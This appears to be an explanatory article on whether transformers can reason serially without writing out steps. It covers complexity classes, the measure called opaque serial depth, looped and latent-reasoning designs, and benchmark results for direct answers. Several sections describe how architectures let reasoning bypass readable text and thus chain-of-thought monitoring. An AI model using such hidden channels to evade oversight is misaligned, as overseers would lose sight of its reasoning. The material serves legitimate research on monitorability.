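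Liu and colleagues write that transformers are "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in general. The proof depends on their stated assumption that some problems in P lie outside NC. They add that physical simulation, sequential decision-making and mathematical question answering are probably inherently serial too. They have a good argument for physics, since billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can imitate any computer.

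The case for mathematical questions is weaker. It relies on a rule of thumb that a problem is likely to be inherently serial if the obvious solution is a long chain of quick steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. The cup game fits that description but has a shortcut. Liu and colleagues compare word problems to evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations, which is P-complete. But in many word problems, each intermediate result feeds into only one later step. The calculation then has the shape of a tree, and logarithmic depth is enough, as Samuel Buss showed in 1987 for formulas made of true and false statements. School problems also tend to have only a handful of steps, so a theory about what happens as problems grow has little bearing on them.

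Running a network many times does not always add serial computation either. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from noise and remove it over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network is in TC0, the model can only solve problems in TC0, even with infinitely many passes. This is because the passes converge on an answer, so a fixed number of them gets close enough. The proof applies only if the network has learned its task well and the complexity of the output does not grow with the problem. A chain of thought avoids this limit because each new token can hold a result the model did not have before.

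### Where the hypothesis stops applying

Liu and colleagues name three limits to their hypothesis. The first is that it concerns the worst case. Even a P-complete problem can have many easy instances. If Rule 110 starts with a row of white cells, for example, every later row is white too. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes a similar point about harder problems in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. He notes that some may have no efficient general solution while neural networks still do fine on the cases people care about. We cannot use complexity theory to determine how often real questions are hard cases.

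An approximate answer may also be enough. Simon's example of the insulated building shows that predicting tomorrow's temperature does not take the very long simulation needed to work out where every air molecule will be. But Liu and colleagues construct decision problems in which even choosing a nearly optimal action is inherently serial. They designed those problems for the proof, so it is unclear how common such problems are in practice. They also cite an experiment in which a simulated humanoid learned to move better with a network of eight layers of width 256 than with one of four layers of width 4,096, even though the wider network has roughly a hundred times as many weights. Depth clearly helped, but perhaps because it made the task easier to learn, not because the task needs many serial steps.

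The remaining limit concerns problems beyond P. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. A computer could check the roughly 45,000 friendships within a group in parallel, and with enough processors it could check every group at once. But there are far too many groups for this to be practical, and a longer chain of thought would not solve that problem either.

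Sudoku, which Liu and colleagues use to introduce their hypothesis, is a borderline case. When generalized to grids of any size, it is, like the Facebook problem, among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A hard Sudoku illustrates serial work only if each number can be deduced from the ones before, without guessing.

### Which separations are still conjectures

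Each class in this section contains the one before it, in the order AC0, TC0, NC1, NC, P and NP. Researchers have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0, but not that any later class is smaller than the next. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that even TC0 and P might be the same. If they were, a fixed-depth network of polynomial width could in theory solve everything that a polynomially long chain of thought can.

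Some limits on harder problems can be proven unconditionally. Deciding who can win at chess on boards of any size, with no limit on the number of moves, is provably outside P and therefore outside TC0. But a polynomially long chain of thought can't solve this problem either, so the result doesn't show that writing out steps helps.

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but TC0 versus NC1 and P versus NC still appeared to be open in early December.

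| Claim | Status in early December 2026 | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 ≠ TC0 | Proved in the 1980s | Whether numerical precision matters |
| TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open | Whether a fixed-depth network can track five cups |
| TC0 ≠ P | Open | Whether long chains of thought let fixed-depth networks solve more problems |
| NC ≠ P | Open | Whether any problem in P is inherently serial |
| P ≠ NP | Open | Whether problems with easily checked solutions are always easy to solve |
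| VP ≠ VNP | Proved in November 2026 | None of the above |

The last row concerns VP versus VNP, which is often described as an algebraic version of P versus NP. VP contains the families of polynomials that small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP also contains others that seemed much harder to compute, and in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that some of them are. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow explains that the result does not carry over to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. The result is also about circuit size rather than depth. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s how to flatten any VP circuit to a depth of about (log n)² while keeping its size polynomial, so depth was never the main obstacle in that setting.

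The other results come no closer to answering the question. In October, OpenAI proved that random numbers do not let computers with very little memory solve more problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The class of problems such computers can solve lies between NC1 and P, but the proof does not separate it from either. Lower bounds on circuit size also remain modest. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a proof that checking a list for duplicates requires circuits that grow faster than the list. Separating P from NC would require a problem in P for which every circuit of small depth grows faster than any polynomial.

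There is also some reason to be cautious about conjectures. Many results about hard problems relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which set a minimum on the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. None of the theorems about transformers described here depends on that hypothesis. It was also a riskier assumption than TC0 ≠ P, because it specified how fast the difficulty grows, while TC0 ≠ P only requires that some problem in P lie outside TC0.

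The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after that refutation. He raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP, according to his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave the question of P versus NC open.

Proofs about these classes would also have limited consequences for models people can build. If TC0 equals P, the fixed-depth networks that could replace long chains of thought might still be far too wide to build, and if they differ, a model with 80 layers can still in principle track five cups through more than 200,000 swaps. For problems of practical length, much depends on how many sequential steps a trained model carries out in its layers.

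## How many sequential steps fit inside one forward pass?

The simplest answer is the number of layers, which is 61 in the largest DeepSeek-V4 model and 126 in the largest Llama 3. But a layer is not a fixed unit of work. An attention step takes more sequential operations than a plain multiplication, and it isn't obvious whether the small rescaling steps between layers count as layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count individual arithmetic operations.

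### Counting the operations

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent operations a model can run without passing through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it by treating the network as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The network's depth is the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same outputs. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of parameters, which rules out a giant lookup table.

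A gate combines only two numbers, so adding n numbers takes ⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ rounds, just as combining n swaps did in the cup game. For example, adding four numbers takes two rounds.

The paper's worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer takes two sequential operations, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to replace a negative result with zero. Each unit in the second layer takes four, one to multiply four numbers by weights, two to add the products in pairs, and one to replace a negative result with zero. The output takes three, one to multiply four numbers by weights and two to add the products. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

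If each layer had 1,024 units instead of four, the depth would be 25. All 16 extra operations come from adding up longer lists.

In a standard transformer, every written token ends one opaque path and starts another, so a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning has the same opaque serial depth as one forward pass on the full text. This holds only if the tokens count as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from material people can understand and nobody has since trained it to use them as a code for something else. Such tokens count as readable even if the reasoning later becomes garbled, so a low depth does not guarantee that a person can follow it.

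### Gemma 3 and mixtures of experts

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these upper bounds by hand, each at the longest input the model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and nearly all of the added depth comes from more layers. Longer inputs add little depth. Each doubling of the input adds eight operations to the smallest model's depth, because only four of its layers attend to the whole input.

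Adding experts, as DeepSeek does, can make a model much bigger without making it deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program to automate the calculation and ran it on a mixture-of-experts design that has 91 billion parameters and uses about 11 billion of them per token. The program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They conclude that experts probably reduce depth.

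That comparison is imperfect because the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and its depth figure is for inputs of 512 tokens rather than 128,000. Depth per layer is about 146 for the mixture-of-experts model and 235 for Gemma, so the number of layers explains much of the gap. Still, a model with 91 billion parameters can be shallower than one with 12 billion.

### What doubling the width buys

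Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> d⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (the length of the list of numbers at each position) and S is the number of tokens in the input. The first term comes from the four long sums each layer computes in a row, two in attention and two in the feed-forward step. Attention also adds up information from all S positions, which gives the second term. The 17 covers the shorter operations.

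Suppose a model has 100 layers, a hidden size of 16,384 and an input of about a million tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the hidden size and input length are 14 and 20, so each layer has a depth of 56 + 20 + 17 = 93, and the whole model has a depth of 9,300. Doubling the hidden size raises this to 9,700, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 18,600. Reaching 18,600 without adding layers would require a hidden size of more than 130 billion.

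Doubling the width also roughly quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the layers only doubles it. The 400 extra operations are of little use for reasoning in steps, because they only add up longer lists and don't give the model another layer in which to use a result it has just computed.

### How little depth has grown

Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the number of active parameters (those used for any one token) to the power 0.26, so a model needs about 16 times as many active parameters to be twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers keep allocating it as they do now, depth will double every three to four years.

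That is much slower than the roughly yearly doubling in task length that Ward and colleagues estimated for direct answers. The two trends come from different sets of models, but if both are roughly right, most of the improvement in direct answers has come from something other than depth, such as better training or more stored knowledge.

Two recent open models are unusually deep for their number of layers. Twice in each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. This adds 100 operations each time, or 12,200 in all. But with so few numbers and no learned weights, the rescaling can't be doing any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3 has layers that keep a running summary of the text, updated at each token. A parallel method can compute the same summary in fewer steps, so the summary adds only moderately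 to the depth. Sheffield and colleagues take this increase more seriously, but think extra layers would probably matter more.

### Why these are upper bounds

Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a network is extremely hard, so researchers construct one circuit and use its depth as an upper bound. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues lowered this bound from 4,490 to 1,954 by letting each gate do more and running more operations in parallel. Their formula gives 1,976 for the same model, so figures from the formula are not comparable with those in the Gemma table.

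The calculation also uses only the network's design, so a Gemma model with random weights, which could not answer any question, would get the same bound as the trained one. Much of the depth comes from arithmetic such as adding 1,152 products, which takes 11 rounds but does not amount to 11 steps of reasoning.

A depth of 9,300 therefore means that no chain of dependent operations in one pass has to be longer than 9,300 operations. The model may reason in far fewer steps, possibly fewer than 100.

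### Looping the layers

Some researchers have built models in which results can reach the lower layers again without becoming text.

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes training one with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two layers process the input, four repeat, and two produce the output. With r loops, a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers in series, or 132 layers for 32 loops. Sheffield's formula gives a depth of about 10,700 for those 132 layers, about twice the 5,300 it gives for Gemma 3 27B.

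Geiping and colleagues tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, letting it write out its working. With one loop it solved none of them. With 32 loops it solved 34.8%, or 42.1% with a more lenient way of reading its answers. The weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the extra loops. But the model had trained with about 32 loops on average, so it was poorly prepared for one.

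A fairer comparison is with a twin model that ran the repeating layers only once in both training and testing. After each had trained on 180 billion tokens, the twin solved 1.8% of the problems and the looped model solved 9.0%. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of depth, because the looped model also did far more computation per token. A wider network using the same amount of computation as the looped model would have been a better test of whether the extra computation had to be serial.

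Training the looped model took about as much computation as training a standard model with 32 billion parameters on the same text. In two earlier failed attempts, one model computed the same numbers for every token and the other learned to ignore the results of its loops. Extra loops also stopped helping much sooner on easier tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, eight loops did nearly as well as 32. Loops can make up for some missing layers, but they don't supply knowledge that the model never learned. OLMo-2, a standard model with seven billion parameters and five times as much training text, solved 62% of the GSM8K problems.

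Loops can add even more depth if they share stored results. Geiping and colleagues tried this to save memory. Sheffield and colleagues point out that sharing them lets early loops on a new token read the results of late loops on earlier tokens, so the depth grows with the length of the text.

### Thoughts without words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the tokens from the reasoning instead. Their method, COCONUT, feeds the top layer's list of numbers back into the model as its next input several times before the model writes an answer. Each of these lists is a "continuous thought". They first trained GPT-2, an old and small model, on written reasoning steps, then replaced those steps with continuous thoughts in stages. For GSM8K, the finished model used six thoughts and no written steps.

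They also tried the same staged training with filler tokens instead of the thoughts, and with neither. Their other main test was ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories, where the model must find a chain of statements linking one category to another.

| What comes before the answer | Staged training? | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | No | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | No | 16.5% | 76.7% |
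| Nothing | Yes | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Filler tokens | Yes | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Continuous thoughts | Yes | 34.1% | 97.0% |

On ProsQA, continuous thoughts beat written steps by almost 20 percentage points. Hao and colleagues argue that this is because a continuous thought can keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one. When they made the model switch to writing partway through, its probabilities were spread over several branches at first and narrowed later. But the model did almost as well after staged training without continuous thoughts, so most of the gain on these puzzles came from the training.

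The GSM8K results are better evidence about serial computation. Filler tokens, which add only width, raised accuracy by 2.5 points to 24.1%. Replacing them with continuous thoughts, which add depth by returning a result to the bottom layer, raised it to 34.1%. This is close to a direct comparison of width with depth, and depth helped much more.

These results come from only one small model, however, and some of the difference may come from training. Hao and colleagues cite an earlier method that removed the written steps more gradually and reached 30.0% without replacing them. Continuous thoughts also did worse than written steps on GSM8K.

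The method makes training slower, because each thought has to be computed before the next one. It also depended on written steps early in training. When the model trained on continuous thoughts from the beginning, it solved only 14.4% of the GSM8K problems, no better than answering directly.

### Sending back more than a token

A full-bandwidth transformer still writes ordinary text, but it also sends the top layer's numbers back to the bottom layer with each token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained versions with one billion parameters in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Their models send back 1,536 numbers with each token, which itself carries about 17 bits.

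Doing this exactly would require training to process the text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues instead train the model normally for the first three quarters of the run, then pass the text through the network two or three times, with each pass using the top-layer results of the one before. All positions can still run in parallel within a pass. Depending on the schedule, this takes 1.28 to 1.5 times as much computing as normal training on the same text.

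They trained a model on 400 billion tokens with the more compute-intensive schedule and then taught it to follow instructions. It solved 73.1% of the GSM8K problems, against 68.4% for a standard model trained on the same amount of text and 70.1% for one trained on a trillion tokens. With the feedback switched off, it solved 68.1%. On HumanEval, a programming test, it beat the standard model trained on 400 billion tokens but not the one trained on a trillion. The model had to read each GSM8K question twice to reach 73.1%; with one reading, it solved 70.7%. Writing each token took only about 2% longer. They have not tried the design on larger models.

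Wang and colleagues say that the feedback does not make the whole computation much deeper. A standard model and theirs both make 1,000 passes in series to write 1,000 tokens. But with the feedback, a chain of operations can run through all 1,000 passes without going through a token. By Sheffield's formula, opaque serial depth rises from about 1,800 to 1.8 million, which makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

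So far, the hidden channel has replaced little of the written reasoning. In one set of tests on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, the median answer fell only from 486 to 467 tokens.

### Fewer words, but not fewer steps

These designs show that sequential steps need not be in words, but none of this supports the strong claim that parallel computation could replace those steps. Looping and continuous thoughts help by adding serial computation before the answer, and full-bandwidth transformers help by carrying more information from one serial step to the next. If anything, the comparison with filler tokens is evidence against the claim.

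Looped models also make direct answers harder to interpret. One that answers at once may have run the same layers dozens of times, so a correct answer could be due to depth rather than width. Outsiders often can't check, because companies rarely publish the designs of their best models. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, but his statement leaves room for a few loops and rules out long chains of continuous thoughts.

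## How well do large models do when they must answer at once?

The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out in one pass, but a trained model may manage far fewer. To measure this, researchers give models problems with short answers and make them answer immediately, without writing out any steps. A model can also fail because it lacks a fact or misreads the question, so researchers compare these scores with the same models' scores when they can write out their steps.

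### Competition maths without working

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on 907 competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle-school students, and most of the others came from Hungarian high-school competitions. Many need only basic algebra followed by some arithmetic. Greenblatt instructed the models to reply with only the number, without explanation or reasoning, and included ten other problems answered that way in the prompt. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with the number.

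Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems directly and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. It therefore needed no written reasoning for about half of the problems it could solve at all.

In a version of the test that showed each question five times, Opus 4.5 correctly counted the 105 ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the one after that has three, so the total is 7 × 5 × 3. The model failed to count the eight three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

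Memorised answers would spoil the comparison. On older, better-known problem sets, Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of the questions directly and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which suggests it had seen the answers in training. On Greenblatt's set, its score fell steadily as the problems got harder. However, Opus 4.5 extracted that set's problems from PDF files with little checking, and Greenblatt thinks more than 2% of the listed answers may be wrong.

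### From scores to minutes

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. This is easier to interpret than a score of 45%, which means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the problems are.

Greenblatt got the human times by asking Opus 4.5 to estimate how many minutes each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. With each question repeated five times, the model solved about half of the problems it had rated at three to four minutes. In a follow-up post, Greenblatt put the model's horizon for direct answers at 3.5 minutes. He estimated that this horizon had been doubling about every nine months for leading models, a little faster than the yearly doubling Ward and colleagues found on a wider range of tasks.

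The time estimates are the weak point, because Opus 4.5 made them and nobody timed any students. If it rated every problem at half its true length, the real horizon would be seven minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with difficulty would distort the doubling time as well. For example, if the model exaggerated how long the hard problems take, progress would look faster than it is. Greenblatt also doubts that estimates below half a minute mean much, and therefore left the weakest models out of some comparisons.

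### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Researchers can give a model more room to compute without letting it write out its reasoning, for example by adding filler tokens. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler tokens add only width, but width can still help with a multi-step problem, for instance by letting the network try many possible intermediate results at once.

Another way is to repeat the question. Attention covers only earlier text, so a network processes the opening words of a question without information from the rest. When it processes those words again in the second copy, it can use the whole question.

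Both methods helped the stronger models on the competition problems:

| Model | Question once | Question five times | Question once, then filler to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

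On a second set, made up of 3,000 arithmetic expressions, repeats raised Opus 4.5's score from 46% with one copy to 55% with two and 60% with ten.

Adding more filler soon stops helping. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 51.0% when the filler counted to 300, 51.5% when it counted to 1,000 and 50.2% when it counted to 3,000. Filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between direct answers and written reasoning, and there is no sign in these scores that a longer count would have closed the rest.

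Greenblatt estimates that repeating the question lengthens a model's time horizon by a factor of about 1.3, and that this factor is roughly the same for every model that benefits. If horizons double every nine months, this gain equals three or four months of progress.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about equally well with and without filler tokens. Earlier researchers had found that models could use filler only after special training on a narrow task. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the first model to show a measurable gain, but nobody seems to have noticed until Greenblatt tested for it more than a year later.

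### More room, or just a different prompt?

For Opus 4.5, at least, the filler tokens themselves improve the score. Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", and a reader objected that this encouraging wording might explain the gain, since models are sensitive to wording. Greenblatt ran the test again with that sentence but no filler, and Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, hardly better than its usual 45.2%. With the filler but no explanation, it scored 50.4%. Calling the numbers "distractor tokens" made no difference, and rows of dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers.

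Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found reasons to doubt that extra computation fully explains why filler helps. They tested 17 kinds of filler, from digits of pi to animal names, on the open model Qwen3-235B. In four-digit multiplication, the kinds that helped most with no solved examples in the prompt hurt performance with ten examples, and vice versa. If filler only provided extra computation, its content shouldn't matter this much.

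They also blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, and the gain remained on multiplication with no solved examples. These positions had no access to the two numbers, so they could not have helped to multiply them. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spreads its attention.

Filler can also lower accuracy in ways that have nothing to do with reasoning. When the filler was a list of fruits, colours or animals, the accuracy on multiplication of another open model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from about 90% to almost zero because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers.

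The evidence for extra computation is better on another of their tasks, counting the variables in a piece of code. Every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B on this task, and animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. A simple classifier using the model's activations at the filler positions also predicted the answer better when the filler was animal names. This shows that the activations contained some information about the answer, but not that the model used it.

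### One operation or several

Baherwani and colleagues also compared 13 models on multiplication and on nested arithmetic, with ten solved examples and filler that counted to 100. These are the scores for six of them:

| Model | Multiplication, direct | With filler | Nested arithmetic, direct | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 97.0% | 51.0% | 61.7% |
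| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 30.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 95.1% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.9% | 16.0% |

Qwen3.5 multiplied four-digit numbers almost perfectly but solved fewer than one in five of the nested problems, which use much smaller numbers. One likely reason is that multiplication suits a wide network, which can multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other at the same time and then add the 16 products.

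A nested problem has five to seven operations, many of which have to wait for others. One of Greenblatt's examples is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means dividing and rounding down. The network can work out 77 − −56 while it does something else, but the other five operations form a chain:

1. −35 × 23 = −805
2. −805 // 30 = −27
3. −27 × −68 = 1,836
4. −65 − 1,836 = −1,901
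5. 133 − −1,901 = 2,034

Training could also explain part of the difference, since models may have practised plain multiplication more than nested expressions. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the nested problems, so one pass can handle a chain of this length. However, OpenAI's interface does not let researchers write the start of the reply, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that selection effects may therefore have influenced GPT-5.5's scores. They also could not control how each provider ran its models, and do not offer their results as a ranking.

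Greenblatt leaves open the possibility that filler and repeats help only with arithmetic. They did help on competition problems where people would find the arithmetic the easy part. But a model may understand such a problem and still fail on the arithmetic, so better arithmetic alone would raise its score. The variable-counting task and questions that chain facts together suggest that filler can help with more than arithmetic.

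### Chains of facts

Competition problems mix algebra, arithmetic and reading, which makes their steps hard to count. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt used questions with a known number of hops. In one three-hop question, the model must name the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. It has to find the age, then the state, then the flower, and begin its reply with the answer.

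| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler to 300 | 60% | 34% |

Guessing would score below 5%, so GPT-4 was at chance on three hops and Opus 4 was not far above it. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

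Missing knowledge cannot explain scores this low. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single lookups correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing.

If Gemini 3 Pro had managed the fourth hop as well as the third, it would have solved about 19% of the four-hop questions. One would expect a fall to chance if the network runs out of layers. But the four-hop questions also rely more on obscure facts, such as the day of the month an Oscar winner was born, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra hop.

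Filler nearly doubled Opus 4's score on two-hop questions and Gemini's on three-hop questions. These questions involve little arithmetic beyond adding a number to 1900 to get a year, so filler can evidently help with more than arithmetic. It is unclear whether filler helps with competition problems in any way other than with the arithmetic.

The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. To discourage it, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, limited the reply to 20 tokens and counted any answer that included reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned without the service showing it. Greenblatt puts the chance that something like this greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%, partly because Gemini did no better than chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped most.

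### Where the facts come from

Greenblatt also tested chaining without recall by giving Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel physics winners by year, so the model only had to find the right entries. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and scored above 75% on four-hop questions.

So the model can follow a chain of three in one pass, but it has trouble recalling each fact from its weights along the way. As in the Tesla example, the order of the layers may be the reason. Attention can read a table in the prompt at many layers, whereas the network may store a fact in only a few. Tables also allow a shortcut like the one for the shuffled cups. While reading a second copy of the tables, the network could link all the entries in one table to their continuations in the next at the same time, shortening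 the chain before it reaches the question.

Facts that a model learned late are even harder for it to combine. Greenblatt cites Balesni and colleagues, who taught models invented facts by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small set of texts). The models were much worse at combining these facts than at combining those from their original training. This may be because a fact that appears in thousands of documents ends up stored in several layers, while a newly taught one does not.

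When the facts are invented, no model can have seen the question and answer together before. In many earlier tests with real facts, models could take shortcuts. A model might name the mother of the singer of "Superstition" just because her name and the song occur in the same articles. Greenblatt tried to prevent this by linking unrelated facts, such as a poet's age at death and a state flower.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that larger models were better at the first hop, working out who the singer is, but not clearly better at using that result for the second. This seemed to count against the weak claim about scale, because a model that fails at the second hop gains little from doing better at the first. Later results are more encouraging, since Gemini 3 Pro solved about six times as many two-hop questions as GPT-4. But they don't establish that size was the cause, because Google and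 OpenAI don't publish the size or depth of these models, and training methods changed a great deal in between.

Opus 4 was better than the newer Opus 4.5 at chaining facts, but clearly worse at maths. One reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much to use and may therefore be a smaller model, though only Anthropic knows whether it is. If so, size may matter more for recalling and chaining facts, while training may matter more for maths.

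Accuracy also depends on how well known the facts are. On two-hop questions about facts that Greenblatt expected to be easier to recall, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, perhaps because it recalls award winners unusually well and this version left them out.

### Adding facts, and a forecast that failed

Some questions require several facts that don't depend on one another, such as "What is the sum of Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades to the Holy Land?" Models were better at adding a given number of facts than at chaining the same number, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. He had thought they might get half of the five-fact sums right.

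Wrong totals were often close to the right one. With six facts to add, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right total about 75% of the time, even though the typical total was 288. Getting an approximate sum in one pass seems to be much easier than getting an exact one.

Leo Gao's failed forecast about uranium and Euler concerned a sum of this kind. Only Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right every time without added help, but two older Claude models also did so when they saw ten solved examples or five copies of the question.

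Gao also asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. This question is harder because the model must then use the sum for another lookup. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed on all 128 tries.

Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong about both questions. For the harder one, that conclusion depends on a single model, Gemini, and on relaxing Gao's rules slightly. Gao had asked for the model's most likely answer, with no randomness in choosing tokens, but at that setting Gemini kept reasoning before it replied. With a little randomness, all eight replies that contained no reasoning were correct.

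A single question can be lucky, so Greenblatt also built a few hundred of each type:

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| What is fact 1 + fact 2? | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Which element has the atomic number fact 1 + fact 2? | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5's score fell by nearly 80 points between the two rows, although the second type of question needs only one more fact than the first. That fact is very easy, since the model can almost always name an element when given its atomic number. If it could use a sum it had computed itself as readily as a number it was given, its score would hardly have dropped. But it cannot begin to look up the element until it has finished the sum. Few results separate width from depth this clearly in a large commercial model.

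### GPT-6 Astra

These limits rose sharply in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of how well the model solves competition maths directly. The institute put its time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling every nine months, an increase that large would take more than two years.

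The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a broader test of 31 sets of short-answer tasks and estimates that the time horizon is most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. The software reported no hidden reasoning on any of the questions.

That range depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail long tasks it was never given. Researchers usually estimate a horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against task length and finding the length at which it falls to 50%. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets, so the curve fell slowly and did not reach 50% until two and a half hours, longer than most of the tasks. To correct for this, the testers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from two to 96 hours and counted them all as failures, which lowered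 the estimate to about 19 minutes. With other choices for the number and length of the imaginary tasks, the middle estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

The raw scores don't depend on that assumption. On 897 competition problems that appear to come from Greenblatt's set, Astra scored 77% when answering directly. Filler numbers up to 500 raised its score by about 12 points, to nearly 90%. Nine months earlier, Opus 4.5 had needed thousands of tokens of written reasoning to reach 90.6% on the full set. If the two sets are as similar as they seem, this is strong evidence for the weak claim, because most of the problems that a leading model had to work through in writing in late 2025 no longer required it.

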